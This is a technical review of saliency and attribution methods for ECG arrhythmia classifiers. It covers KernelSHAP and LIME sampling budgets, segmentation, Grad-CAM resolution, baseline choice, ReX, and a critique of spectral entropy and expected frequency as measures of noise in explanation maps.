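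Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error among the scores is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest score. To estimate the standard error for ordinary KernelSHAP, the user repeats the method on smaller batches, measures the spread of the scores across batches and scales it down by the $1/n$ rule. For a raw ECG, even these smaller batches need well over 3,600 copies each.

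This rule is strict. In the earlier Shapley example, if the true scores run from 0 to 0.05, the standard error has to fall to 0.0005, which takes 40,000 orderings, or 144 million runs of the classifier. At a thousandth of a second per run, explaining one ten-second ECG would take 40 hours, although 400 orderings were enough to make the important sample visible. But the rule is good at rejecting maps that contain only noise. The range of 3,600 random normal scores is about 7 standard errors however many orderings are used, so the ratio of standard error to range stays near 14% and never gets close to 1%.

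Some software already has safeguards. The documentation of the separate SHAP library gives an automatic budget of twice the number of features plus 2,048, which is 9,248 runs for this ECG. ModelOriented's R package kernelshap returns standard errors and a convergence flag when it samples, and its developers have removed the unpaired option. LIME has received less attention of this kind. Covert and Lee note that other researchers had reported high variance in LIME with too few samples, and they suggest that their convergence check might also work there.

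A sufficient budget may not make the map smooth. Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, explained a classifier of single heartbeats with 216 inputs. If they used the SHAP library's automatic budget, KernelSHAP had 2,480 runs, over eleven times the number of features. Its map still jumped abruptly from point to point, while the gradient and DeepLIFT maps were smoother. Beck and John compared the maps by eye on one heartbeat and did not measure noise, so the jumps could be remaining sampling error or the classifier's response to missing samples.

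### Grouping samples into segments

Switching whole stretches of the trace on and off together reduces the number of unknowns. Captum's *KernelShap* documentation recommends grouping the input into a small number of features, and its example uses 200 copies for an input with 16 values.

Grouping the voltage samples into 36 segments of 100 lets the same 90,000 runs cover 2,500 orderings instead of 25. If the contributions had the same standard deviation as before, the standard error would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. Removing a segment will usually change the output more than removing one sample, but even with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be only 0.006. For the regression methods, 25 copies are still too few for 36 segments and would be barely enough for 20 half-second segments.

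Kelly and Blake used *LIMESegment*, a version of LIME for time series, in place of standard LIME. Sivill and Flach (2022) argue in *LIMESegment* that earlier adaptations of LIME ignored the structure of a time series. According to lecture slides from the University of Würzburg, the method divides the series into homogeneous stretches at points where its behaviour changes, then proceeds much like ordinary LIME. Schlegel et al. (2021), in *TS-MULE*, offer five other ways to divide a series, including windows of equal length and windows that grow exponentially towards the end. They designed these for forecasting, where the latest values often matter most. On a 3,600-sample ECG, the last exponential window would cover about half of the trace.

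Every sample in a segment gets the same score, so the map loses any detail within the segment. If a 100-sample segment contains a 29-sample QRS complex and a flat stretch, the map cannot show that the classifier used only the complex. If one half of a segment raises the class score and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the segment may score zero. Chockler and colleagues point out that LIME never refines its initial segmentation, so a crude division puts irrelevant parts of the input into the explanation. Placing segment boundaries at change points doesn't solve this, because change points depend only on the trace, not on how the classifier uses it.

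A segmented map also has a constant score within each segment, so it looks clean even if the scores are wrong. Any measure of graininess will tend to be lower for it than for a map with one score per sample, so a fair comparison of two methods should use the same segments for both.

Hospital ECGs usually have twelve leads, each a separate trace of the same heartbeats. *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) rejected LIMESegment for yearly data with several variables because the method handles only one series at a time. A twelve-lead version would need a rule for whether a segment covers one lead or all twelve. Segmenting each lead separately multiplies the number of unknowns by twelve, but if the leads share segments, the explanation can't show which lead mattered.

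### What a linear surrogate leaves out

With more copies, each method gets closer to the scores it would return with unlimited copies. Those scores can still misrepresent the classifier. LIME's can do so partly because its surrogate model, a simple linear model that approximates the classifier, cannot represent features that work only in combination.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when five particular segments are all present and 0 otherwise, as it might for a rhythm class that depends on several beats in a row. LIME switches each segment on half the time. When a given segment is on, the other four are all on in 1 of 16 copies, and when it is off, the output is always 0, so the segment's LIME score is 1/16. Its Shapley value is 1/5, because the five segments share the credit equally. If the class depends on ten segments, the LIME score of each falls to 1/512, or about 0.002, and a segment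 that raises the output by 0.01 on its own would rank above all ten.

LIME gives more weight to copies that are similar to the original, which should reduce this problem by favoring copies with few segments missing. With Captum's default settings and a zero baseline, however, a copy that keeps half of the trace's energy gets 96% of the weight of an intact copy, so the weighting has almost no effect.

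### Grad-CAM's six values

Grad-CAM makes no random copies of the input, so it returns the same map every time. Its accuracy in time depends on the late convolutional layer it uses, which has only six positions in Kelly and Blake's network. The software gives each position an equal share of the ten-second trace and interpolates linearly between the six values to produce 3,600 scores.

Each value therefore represents 600 voltage samples, or 1.67 seconds, about two heartbeats at a normal resting rate. A single high value with zeros on either side becomes a triangle 3.3 seconds wide at its base, roughly 40 times the width of a normal QRS complex. Peaks can only fall at the centres of the six shares. If the decisive beat lies on the border between two shares, the nearest possible peak is 0.83 seconds away, about one heartbeat.

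This stretching may explain why Grad-CAM highlighted the general area of the premature beat in Kelly and Blake's study but missed the beat itself, and they suspect it too. They also doubt whether each position in the layer should be assigned an equal share of the input, though they see no clear alternative. Each position responds to a section of the input that overlaps with its neighbours', and the part that influences it most need not be in the middle.

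Six values over ten seconds cannot represent anything faster than 0.3 cycles per second, and a resting heart beats at least once a second. A Grad-CAM map of this network therefore could not separate one beat from the next, even if the classifier relied on a single beat. Linear interpolation between the values adds no measurements, and the smoothness it creates accounts for much of the map's low spectral entropy. A finer map would require an earlier layer with more positions or a network that downsamples the trace less.

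### The choice of baseline

DeepLIFT and the SHAP methods explain the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a baseline. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.1 for each millivolt at the top of a QRS complex, where the trace measures 1.2 millivolts. That sample's attribution is 0.12 with a baseline of zero, 0.02 with an average normal beat that measures 1.0 millivolts there, and −0.03 with a beat that measures 1.5 millivolts. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values give the same values because this part of the classifier is linear. Each value is correct for its baseline, so sampling more orderings with the zero baseline would still give 0.12.

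Captum uses a baseline of zero for KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling if the user gives none. The map can then miss the feature that decided the class. For example, a classifier may recognise a rhythm class by a missing beat, which appears in the trace as a long flat stretch near zero. Replacing these samples with zero barely changes the input, so their Shapley values are close to zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference also gives them values close to zero, because the input there barely differs from the reference. The map will highlight the beats around the gap and leave the gap blank.

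Another option is to average over real recordings, as Covert and Lee do when they define $v(S)$ for SHAP by filling in the missing features from other examples in the data. This avoids a single arbitrary baseline, but for an ECG it means splicing individual voltages from one patient into another patient's trace. The beats won't line up, so the copies have jagged edges that no heart produces. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a similar problem with LIME, whose added noise can break the dependence between successive values of a series. A classifier's response to such copies may be a poor guide to how it treats real traces, and a spliced recording, like a flat line, is not a neutral baseline.

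### How ReX searches

ReX needs only the class the classifier returns, not gradients or probabilities. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that preserves the original class when a preset masking value replaces all other pixels. Finding a smallest set would take too long, so ReX searches for one that preserves the class and is nearly as small.

A simplified version of the search would start on an ECG by dividing the trace into four parts of 900 samples and testing all 14 ways of keeping some parts and masking the others. If one part is enough, it scores 1, and the search divides it into four parts of 225 samples. If the class depends on both an early beat and an ordinary beat from another part, both parts score 1/2 and the search continues in each. After three rounds, the parts are about 56 samples long, or 0.16 seconds. If a single part is enough every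 time, this takes only 42 runs of the classifier.

Unlike LIME, ReX does not depend on one fixed segmentation, and it tests each candidate on the classifier instead of on a linear surrogate. On photographs, its explanations covered an average of between 3% and 5% of the image. Its scores can still depend on where the cuts fall. A cut through the middle of an early beat might leave neither half sufficient, so both halves lose credit. Repeating the search with different cuts and averaging the scores reduces this error, just as using more orderings reduces sampling error.

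Repetition does not help if several parts of the trace are each sufficient for the classification. When a trace has two early beats and either is enough on its own, a smallest sufficient set contains only one of them. A reader could easily conclude that the other beat is irrelevant, although the classifier would have reached the same class from it.

The masking value causes another systematic error. Chockler and colleagues defend masking for photographs on the grounds that covering part of a scene leaves the rest unchanged and the picture still valid. The argument is weaker for an ECG. A flat patch in the middle of a trace looks like a pause in the heartbeat or a loose electrode, and a classifier may have learned to recognise either one. If the class depends on a missing beat, a masked trace could keep that class because of the gap the mask created. ReX would then classify the unmasked part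 as sufficient, and further rounds with the same masking value would give the same result.

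## Spectral entropy as a measure of noise

Sampling error, coarse resolution and masking all distort an attribution map, but a user who has only the finished map can't tell by how much. In a June 2026 paper accepted at that year's European Signal Processing Conference (EUSIPCO), Kelly and Blake propose measuring the noise with a single number, the map's spectral entropy. This measures, in bits, how evenly the map's power is spread across low and high frequencies. They reason that a clean map has power at only a few frequencies, while noise adds power at all of them.

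### Counting peaks

The year before, the same researchers had tried a simpler measure of noise, the number of peaks in each map. Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used it in *SpecReX*, which adapts ReX to Raman spectra. These spectra record how a sample shifts the wavelength of laser light, and doctors hope to use them for diagnosis.

The spectra were simulated so that the correct number of peaks in a map would be known. In the simplest dataset, one class had a peak at position 250, another had one at position 750, and every spectrum also had a decoy peak at a random position. A third class lacked both distinguishing peaks, which discouraged the network from relying on anything else. A clean map for either of the first two classes should have one peak.

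ReX returned 2.2 peaks on average for the first class and 1.8 for the second, while three SHAP variants returned between 276 and 285. In a harder dataset, each spectrum had 18 peaks, only one of which mattered. The SHAP variants returned 582 to 601 peaks, and ReX returned 1.1 for one class and 10.7 for the other. ReX did worst on a class defined by two peaks together, where it returned 22.6 peaks.

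A peak count gives equal weight to tall peaks and barely visible ones. In white noise, one point in three is higher than both its neighbours, however weak the noise is, so faint noise can add hundreds of peaks to an otherwise perfect map. The three SHAP variants work quite differently but gave almost identical counts, which suggests that the counts consisted mostly of such faint peaks.

Spectral entropy is much less sensitive to faint ripples because it weights each frequency by its power. In a map with one broad hump, white noise that makes up a thousandth of the power raises the entropy by only about 0.02 bits. The measure also needs no ground truth, so it works on real ECGs.

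### From scores to bits

The calculation starts with a map of $N$ scores, $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$, and sets the negative ones to zero. A Fourier transform then compares the result with waves that complete $k$ cycles over the length of the map:

$$x_n = \max(a_n, 0), \qquad X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The size of $X_k$ shows how strongly the map oscillates at frequency $k$. The periodogram, the simplest estimate of a power spectrum, squares this size:

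$$P_k = \frac{c_k}{f_s N}\,|X_k|^2$$

Here $f_s$ is the sample rate. The factor $c_k$ is 2 for most frequencies, because each has a mirror image in the upper half of the transform, and 1 for the highest frequency, which has none. Dividing by the total turns the powers into shares, and the last step takes their entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_j P_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For example, a map with the four scores 3, −1, 1 and −2 becomes 3, 0, 1, 0 after the first step. The wave with one cycle gives $X_1 = 3 - 1 = 2$, and the wave with two cycles gives $X_2 = 3 + 1 = 4$. Their squares are 4 and 16, and doubling the first gives 8 and 16. The shares are one third and two thirds, so the spectral entropy is 0.92 bits.

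The periodogram formula needs a sample rate, which an attribution map doesn't really have because it isn't a recorded signal. The choice of rate doesn't affect the entropy, because the factor $1/(f_s N)$ appears in every $P_k$ and in their sum, so it cancels when we divide each power by the sum to get its share. The rate only changes how frequencies are labelled. The same frequency is 18 cycles per second at a rate of 360 and 0.05 cycles per sample at a rate of 1.

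The average level of the map makes a much bigger difference. After the first step no score is below zero, so the average is usually well above zero and would put a large share of the spectrum's power at frequency 0. The *periodogram* function in SciPy, a Python library, subtracts the average by default. For a 3,600-sample ECG, this leaves 1,800 frequencies. The entropy reaches its maximum of $\log_2 1800 = 10.81$ bits when they all have equal power.

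The maximum spectral entropy depends on the number of samples, so scores from maps of different lengths are not comparable. Reducing the sample rate of a ten-second trace from 360 to 180 samples per second lowers the entropy of a white-noise map by one bit, because it removes half the frequencies. A map with one broad hump keeps the same entropy, because it had almost no power at those frequencies.

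Setting negative scores to zero affects the methods unequally. Grad-CAM and ReX don't return negative scores, so their maps don't change. DeepLIFT and the SHAP methods do, and Blake and colleagues note that SHAP scores can be negative even at the peak that separates the classes. Removing these scores can therefore remove part of the model signal. Setting scores to zero can also add new frequencies. A single smooth wave around zero has an entropy of 0 bits, but cutting off its lower halves leaves sharp corners and raises the entropy to 0.7 bits. A map with no positive scores becomes a row of zeros, and its spectral entropy is undefined.

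### Six methods on 1,000 ECGs

Kelly and Blake applied the measure to maps of 1,000 ten-second ECGs from the MIT-BIH database, using six explanation methods at their default settings. Their description matches Plawiak's *ECG signals (1000 fragments)* (2017), a public dataset that they do not cite. Plawiak drew 1,000 non-overlapping fragments at random from 45 patients, using one lead. The 17 classes are normal rhythm, pacemaker rhythm and 15 disorders, each with at least 10 fragments.

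The network's design comes from *Arrhythmia Classifier Using Convolutional Neural Network with Adaptive Loss-aware Multi-bit Networks Quantization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Kelly and Blake also had 20 ECGs with annotated ventricular beats, so they could compare the maps with the part of each recording that an expert would look at.

| Method | Mean spectral entropy (bits) | Number of equally strong frequencies with the same entropy |
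|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| ReX | 1.93 | 3.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 9.04 | 526 |
| GradientSHAP | 9.16 | 572 |
| LIME | 10.20 | 1,176 |
| KernelSHAP | 10.21 | 1,184 |

The last column is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally strong waves that would have the same entropy. It is about two for a typical Grad-CAM map and more than five hundred for a DeepLIFT map.

Kelly and Blake treat high entropy as a sign of self-noise. On this reading, Grad-CAM and ReX add little noise, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP add a lot, and KernelSHAP's maps are almost all noise. Kelly and Blake both work on ReX, which is a reason to check whether the measure favors it, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

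They distinguish precision from accuracy. Spectral entropy is supposed to measure precision, meaning how free of noise a map is, and cannot show whether the map highlights the right place. Grad-CAM had the lowest entropy of the six methods, but on the premature beat it highlighted the general area and missed the beat itself.

Interpreting entropy as self-noise also depends on Kelly and Blake's assumption of locality, that the network's evidence lies in just a few points of the trace. Without this assumption, a map might be busy because the network uses much of the trace. The assumption is plausible for one abnormal beat in an otherwise ordinary recording, but much less plausible for normal rhythm, which depends on every beat, or for pacemaker rhythm, where the pacemaker may trigger beat after beat.

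The network's design lets it use the whole trace. Given the layer sizes in the paper, a position in the middle of the last convolutional layer can depend on up to 3,455 of the 3,600 samples.

Sun and colleagues' data split is another reason for doubt. They trained on a random 80% of their 1,000 fragments and tested on the rest. If the fragments came from the same 45 patients, each patient contributed about 22 on average, so nearly every patient in the test set also had fragments in the training set. A network can do well on such a test partly by learning what each patient's ordinary beats look like. If Kelly and Blake's copy learned this, a faithful map would show high saliency along the whole trace.

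### Two values for LIME

The paper's results for LIME are inconsistent. The table lists an entropy of 10.20 bits, a figure shows 3.73, and the text describes LIME's entropy as "relatively low", which fits only the smaller number. If 3.73 belongs to a single example, it is still very unusual for a group that averages 10.20.

The smaller number fits the method better, because Sivill and Flach's LIMESegment gives every sample in a segment the same score. If the segments are 200 samples long and their scores are completely random, the spectral entropy is about 3.9 bits. To reach 10.20, the map would have to change from one sample to the next.

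Ordinary LIME with one feature per voltage sample could easily reach 10.20. With 25 altered copies, it can return at most 25 non-zero scores, and the positive ones become a few isolated spikes at irregular places. Such a map has an entropy of about 10.2 bits. The table may therefore show results for ordinary LIME and the figure results for LIMESegment, or someone may have made a copying error next to KernelSHAP's 10.21. It is unclear from the paper which explanation is right, so no ranking should rely on LIME's position.

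Kelly and Blake also announce the entropy of the annotated maps, which would show what a map that agreed perfectly with the expert should score, but they give no value. Treating the annotation as a map with ones in the marked stretch and zeros elsewhere gives an estimate of 5.4 bits for a stretch of 100 samples and 4.4 bits for one of 200. A map that agreed perfectly with the expert would therefore score well above both Grad-CAM and ReX, and a user who took the lowest entropy as best would reject it.

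### Scores for maps with known content

Applying the formula to invented maps shows what the measure responds to, because each map's content is known exactly. The scores below are for invented maps of 3,600 samples, with the average subtracted, and are not results from Kelly and Blake's experiments.

| Invented map | Spectral entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Smooth wave with ten full cycles | 0 |
| Scores that alternate between 1 and 0 at every sample | 0 |
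| Six values that alternate between 1 and 0, stretched to full length | 1.1 |
| Twelve evenly spaced narrow humps ($s = 10$) | 2.7 |
| One broad hump ($s = 100$) | 3.0 |
| Random scores, constant within 100-sample segments | 4.8 |
| One narrow hump ($s = 10$) | 6.4 |
| Twelve evenly spaced spikes, each one sample wide | 7.2 |
| White noise | 10.2 |
| One spike, one sample wide | 10.8 |

White noise has a spectral entropy below the maximum of 10.81 bits because its power is equal at all frequencies only on average. In a single random map, some frequencies have several times the average power and others have almost none. The power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, which lowers the expected entropy by $(1-\gamma)/\ln 2 = 0.61$ bits, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The expected entropy is therefore 10.20 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits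 across maps.

KernelSHAP's mean of 10.21 and the table's value of 10.20 for LIME are both almost exactly the value for white noise. The match also indicates that Kelly and Blake's software removed the average. If it had not, roughly a third of the power in a white-noise map would be at frequency 0 after negative scores were removed, and the entropy would be about 7.9 bits.

The humps are bell curves with a standard deviation of $s$ samples. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, and narrow curves have wide transforms. For a hump of width $s$, the power falls off with frequency as $e^{-(2\pi k s/N)^2}$. This is half a bell curve with a standard deviation of $405/s$ frequencies, and its entropy is

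$$H \approx \log_2\!\left(\frac{837}{s}\right)$$

The formula gives 6.4 bits for $s = 10$, where the hump covers roughly 40 samples, or about one QRS complex. For $s = 100$ it gives 3.1 bits, or 3.0 after subtracting the average. Halving the width adds one bit.

### Concentrated maps score badly

The single spike has the highest entropy in the table, above white noise, even though no map could be cleaner, with only one non-zero score at one voltage sample. Its entropy is high because a short event contains many frequencies. A spike is the sum of waves of every frequency at equal strength, aligned so that they all peak at the same moment and cancel out everywhere else.

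Adding stronger white noise to the spike lowers the spectral entropy from 10.81 towards 10.20, so the noisier map counts as slightly cleaner by this measure.

Audio engineers have long used the evenness of a spectrum to tell a musical tone from hiss. This works for sound because a tone lasts a long time at a few frequencies. An attribution map for a premature beat, by contrast, should have high scores only for a moment.

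The locality assumption is supposed to justify reading high entropy as noise, but it implies that a perfect map has high entropy too. If the network's evidence lies in just a few points, an exact map consists of a few narrow spikes, and their entropy is between about 10.2 and 10.8 bits unless they are evenly spaced. The problem is smaller if "a few points" means a continuous stretch the length of a beat, but such a stretch still has an entropy of about 4 to 6 bits.

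Suppose an ECG has twelve evenly spaced beats, one of which has an abnormal shape, and the classifier uses only that one. A correct map has one hump, on the abnormal beat, and a spectral entropy of 6.4 bits. A map with an identical hump on all twelve beats has an entropy of 2.7 bits, because a regular pattern needs fewer frequencies. A user who preferred lower entropy would choose the second map, even though it does not single out the abnormal beat.

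### Position, frequency and heart rhythm

Moving the hump in the saliency map from the abnormal beat to any other beat doesn't change the entropy, and neither does reversing the map in time. The power spectrum contains the strength of each wave but not the positions of its peaks, so no measure computed from it alone can detect that a map highlights the wrong place. This is consistent with Kelly and Blake's claim that they measure precision, not accuracy.

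The entropy also does not depend on which frequencies hold the power. Saliency scores that alternate between 1 and 0 at every sample have the finest possible grain, yet their entropy is 0 bits, the same as for a slow wave, because all the power is at a single frequency. Gradient methods can produce this checkerboard pattern when the network has layers that downsample the data. A strong checkerboard on top of a busy map would lower the map's entropy.

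Small details can have a large effect on spectral entropy, even for very simple maps. A smooth wave with ten full cycles scores 0 bits, but one with ten and a half scores about 2. The periodogram treats the map as a loop, and the extra half cycle means the end of the wave doesn't join up with the beginning, which spreads power over neighbouring frequencies. The resulting change of about 2 bits is larger than the difference between Grad-CAM and ReX in Kelly and Blake's study, which is 0.86 bits.

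The patient's heart rhythm also affects the score. Suppose a map puts one spike on every beat. At 60 beats per minute, ten evenly spaced spikes score 7.5 bits, and at 120 beats per minute, twenty score 6.5. If the beats come at irregular times, as in atrial fibrillation, the score is about 10.2. Even shifting each of twelve spikes at random by about 10 samples, or 28 milliseconds, raises the score from 7.2 to roughly 10.1. The effect is weaker for broad humps but still present.

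A difference in entropy between rhythm classes therefore does not show that one class gets noisier explanations. Comparing methods is safer, because all six explained the same 1,000 ECGs.

### Coarse maps score well

Most of the difference between the methods could come from how finely they divide the trace. Grad-CAM stretches six values to 3,600 scores, and the most jagged map that six values can make alternates between high and low. If the stretching is linear and holds the end values constant up to the edges, this map scores 1.1 bits, almost the same as Grad-CAM's mean of 1.07. Grad-CAM therefore scores low at this resolution whatever the six values are, so a low score is very little evidence of whether they are right.

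ReX probably benefits too. Its mean entropy is 1.93 bits, the same as that of a single smooth hump with $s = 200$. Such a hump is about 1.3 seconds wide at half its height, longer than a heartbeat at an ordinary resting rate. Entropy can't show whether ReX's maps have this shape, but a single hump narrow enough to isolate one QRS complex would have much higher entropy.

With the value of 3.73 for LIME, the methods fall into two groups. Grad-CAM, ReX and LIMESegment, which assigned scores to whole regions, all have a spectral entropy below 4 bits. DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP, which scored each voltage sample separately, are all above 9 bits. Kelly and Blake conclude that the first group adds less noise. The first group's lower resolution would explain the difference equally well, and the study can't separate the two explanations because it tests no method at both resolutions.

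Lowering the resolution of a map reduces its entropy even when the scores are random. One random score per sample gives 10.2 bits, while one per 100-sample segment gives 4.8, though the coarser map contains no more information about the classifier. Smoothing also lowers the entropy. White noise blurred with a Gaussian of $s = 10$ has an entropy of about 5.8 bits, less than the 6.4 bits of a correct, noise-free hump of the same width.

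To separate noise from resolution, all the methods would have to use the same segments. Captum already allows this for KernelSHAP, and averaging DeepLIFT's scores within each segment would be easy.

### Where the measure is useful

Spectral entropy is a sensitive detector of maps that contain only white noise, which all score within a few hundredths of a bit of 10.20. A developer can compute it in milliseconds, and doing so would have exposed the problem with KernelSHAP's default of 25 altered copies without expert annotation. A map that scores 10.20 needs a closer look, because a map with a few correct spikes at irregular places scores about the same as noise.

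The mean scores for DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP lie more than 50 standard deviations below the value for white noise, so their typical maps are clearly not pure white noise, even though a score above 9 may look nearly as bad as KernelSHAP's.

The measure also works well for comparing maps that differ only in their amount of white noise, if the underlying pattern is smooth. For example, a broad hump with $s = 100$, plus noise that holds half of the total power, has an entropy of about 7.6 bits. If the noise comes from Shapley sampling, using four times as many orderings reduces its power to a quarter and lowers the entropy to about 5.2 bits. Using sixteen times as many lowers the entropy to 3.7 bits, close to the 3.0 bits of the hump alone.

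A user could run this check on a real ECG by computing its explanation with more and more samples. The classifier and the trace stay the same, so any fall in the score must come from a reduction in the explanation method's sampling error. Once the score levels off, more samples won't help. The remaining roughness could come from the classifier or from a systematic error such as a poor baseline.

### Tracing the noise to its source

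A single entropy value doesn't show how much of a saliency map is noise. For example, a score of 9.1 bits lies between the means for DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. A map with a broad hump ($s = 100$) has this score when white noise makes up about 73% of its power. A noise-free map with a hump only a few samples wide ($s = 1.5$) has the same score, but it is an exact explanation of a classifier that relies on one sharp corner in the trace.

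Even if a user knew that 73% of the power was noise, they could not tell from that number whether the noise came from the classifier or the saliency method. Running DeepLIFT repeatedly doesn't help, because every run returns the same map with the same entropy, so the user still can't tell how much of the map's 9.04 bits comes from the network and how much from DeepLIFT's own rules.

In their work on spectra, Blake and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a network has learned spurious features or the explanation tool has picked out the wrong regions. They plan to mix known molecules in the laboratory so that they know the real chemical difference between the classes. This would be a better test than any measure of texture, but knowing what separates the classes would not establish what the network uses. Even on simulated spectra with one distinguishing peak per class, their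 networks reached only about 83% accuracy, so the networks had not fully learned the one difference between the classes.

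## Expected frequency, singular values and map entropy

An experiment can help identify the source of a saliency map's grain by changing only the classifier, not the explanation method, and measuring how much the grain changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, using a measure they call expected frequency.

### Expected frequency

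The expected frequency of a map is the average of the frequencies it contains, weighted by their power:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S$ is the map's power spectrum over the pixels, scaled to a total power of 1. An image has frequencies in every direction, so the spectrum is first averaged over directions. Grainy maps have a high expected frequency.

The same formula would give an ECG map a value in cycles per second. A smooth wave that completes ten cycles in ten seconds has an expected frequency of 1, and a map that alternates between 1 and 0 at every sample has the highest possible value, 180. Spectral entropy is 0 bits for both maps, so it can't distinguish them, but expected frequency can. Expected frequency can't distinguish a single clean spike from white noise, because both have power spread evenly up to 180 cycles per second and therefore an expected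 frequency of 90.

Before computing the spectrum, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each score with its rank within the map. This stops a few huge gradients from dominating, but it also magnifies faint noise. Suppose an ECG map has scores near 1 on one beat and random scores below 0.001 on the other 3,500 samples. Ranking spreads those 3,500 scores over almost the whole range of ranks, so a map that looked clean becomes mostly white noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that ranking is very sensitive to small variations and average the spectra of 1,000 images to compensate. Averaging makes the result more repeatable, but faint scores still count as much as strong ones.

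### From sharp transitions to grainy maps

Their theorem connects the power spectrum of the class score as pixel values change to the power spectrum of the gradient map from pixel to pixel. According to the theorem, if neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, a network with sharp transitions in its output also has a gradient map with a lot of fine-grained variation.

The proof approximates the trained network as a sum of bumps, each centred on one training image, as is common for very wide networks. It then analyses a single bump, such as $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between a pixel in the new image and the same pixel in the training image. This bump is pointed, so its slope is $+1$ just below $\Delta = 0$ and $-1$ just above it. Across the new image, $\Delta$ passes through zero wherever the image changes from darker than the training image to brighter. The slope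 jumps there, creating a sharp step in the gradient map that contains many high frequencies. With a rounded bump such as $e^{-\Delta^2}$, the slope passes gradually through zero and the map stays smooth.

This reasoning holds only if neighbouring inputs are correlated. If neighbouring pixels were unrelated, $\Delta$ would vary randomly between them, and the map would be jagged even for a rounded bump. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that a network trained on smooth images learns smooth features, and that their assumption does not cover sharp edges. An ECG meets the condition along the flat stretches and the T wave, where neighbouring voltages are nearly equal. The QRS complex is like a sharp edge in an image, so the theorem is least reliable in the part of the trace that often matters most.

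The proof also has a gap because it applies the bump to each pixel separately. If the bump instead depends on the Euclidean distance between two whole images, its gradient at each pixel is proportional to the difference between the images at that pixel. Two smooth images therefore give a smooth map whether the top of the bump is pointed or rounded. The theorem makes the connection plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

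### Smoothing the ReLU

A ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For the experiments, SoftPlus, a rounded version, took its place:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply the function bends. With $\beta = 0.9$, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x$ goes from −2.4 to 2.4. With $\beta = 10$, the same rise occurs between −0.22 and 0.22, and as $\beta$ grows further, the function approaches a ReLU.

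Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST (28×28 pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (32×32 photographs) and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two sizes of roughly 112×112 and 224×224 pixels. They used ten random seeds for each dataset and image size. They stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy (80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette) so that smooth and sharp networks would be about equally accurate. All explanations were plain gradients.

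In all four settings, the expected frequency rose on average as $\beta$ increased. For the Imagenette network they examined in most detail, it was 0.202 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.390 with ReLUs. The units are meaningful only for comparison. The explanation method was the same, so the difference must come from the classifiers. Nearly half of the expected frequency in the ReLU network's maps therefore depended on the activation function.

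The effect is less clear outside these conditions. When the networks trained for about 200 epochs with no accuracy limit, the trend weakened, and the smoothest networks were less accurate. In a vision transformer, the order was reversed. The plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLUs and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth activation function that transformers often use.

Batch normalisation also added a lot of high-frequency power, skip connections added a little, and depth made hardly any difference. In Balduzzi and colleagues' work on shattered gradients, depth made gradients noisier and skip connections made them less noisy, but they measured how the gradient of an untrained network changes from one input to another. Expected frequency describes how the gradient of a trained network varies across one image, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

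### The explanation gap

Many explanation methods make a map smoother by explaining a slightly different function. SmoothGrad, for example, returns the gradient of a blurred copy of the classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a copy a surrogate, and they define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the gradients of the classifier $f$ and the surrogate $\tilde f$:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2\, dx$$

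The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition. Most other methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the integral cannot be computed directly. The substitute for the gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the plain gradient.

The table gives the expected frequency of each method's maps, averaged over 1,000 images, with the gap in brackets. The two small networks were trained on Imagenette, and the other two on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.

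| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, SoftPlus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
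| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

The paper prints Grad-CAM's expected frequency on ResNet-50 as 1.133, but only 0.133 fits the stated gap of 0.130.

Grad-CAM has the largest gap in every network except the small ReLU network, where SmoothGrad's is slightly larger. SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% in that network but by only 6% in ResNet-50. This fits the large gain Muzellec and colleagues got by filtering out the fine variation that SmoothGrad leaves.

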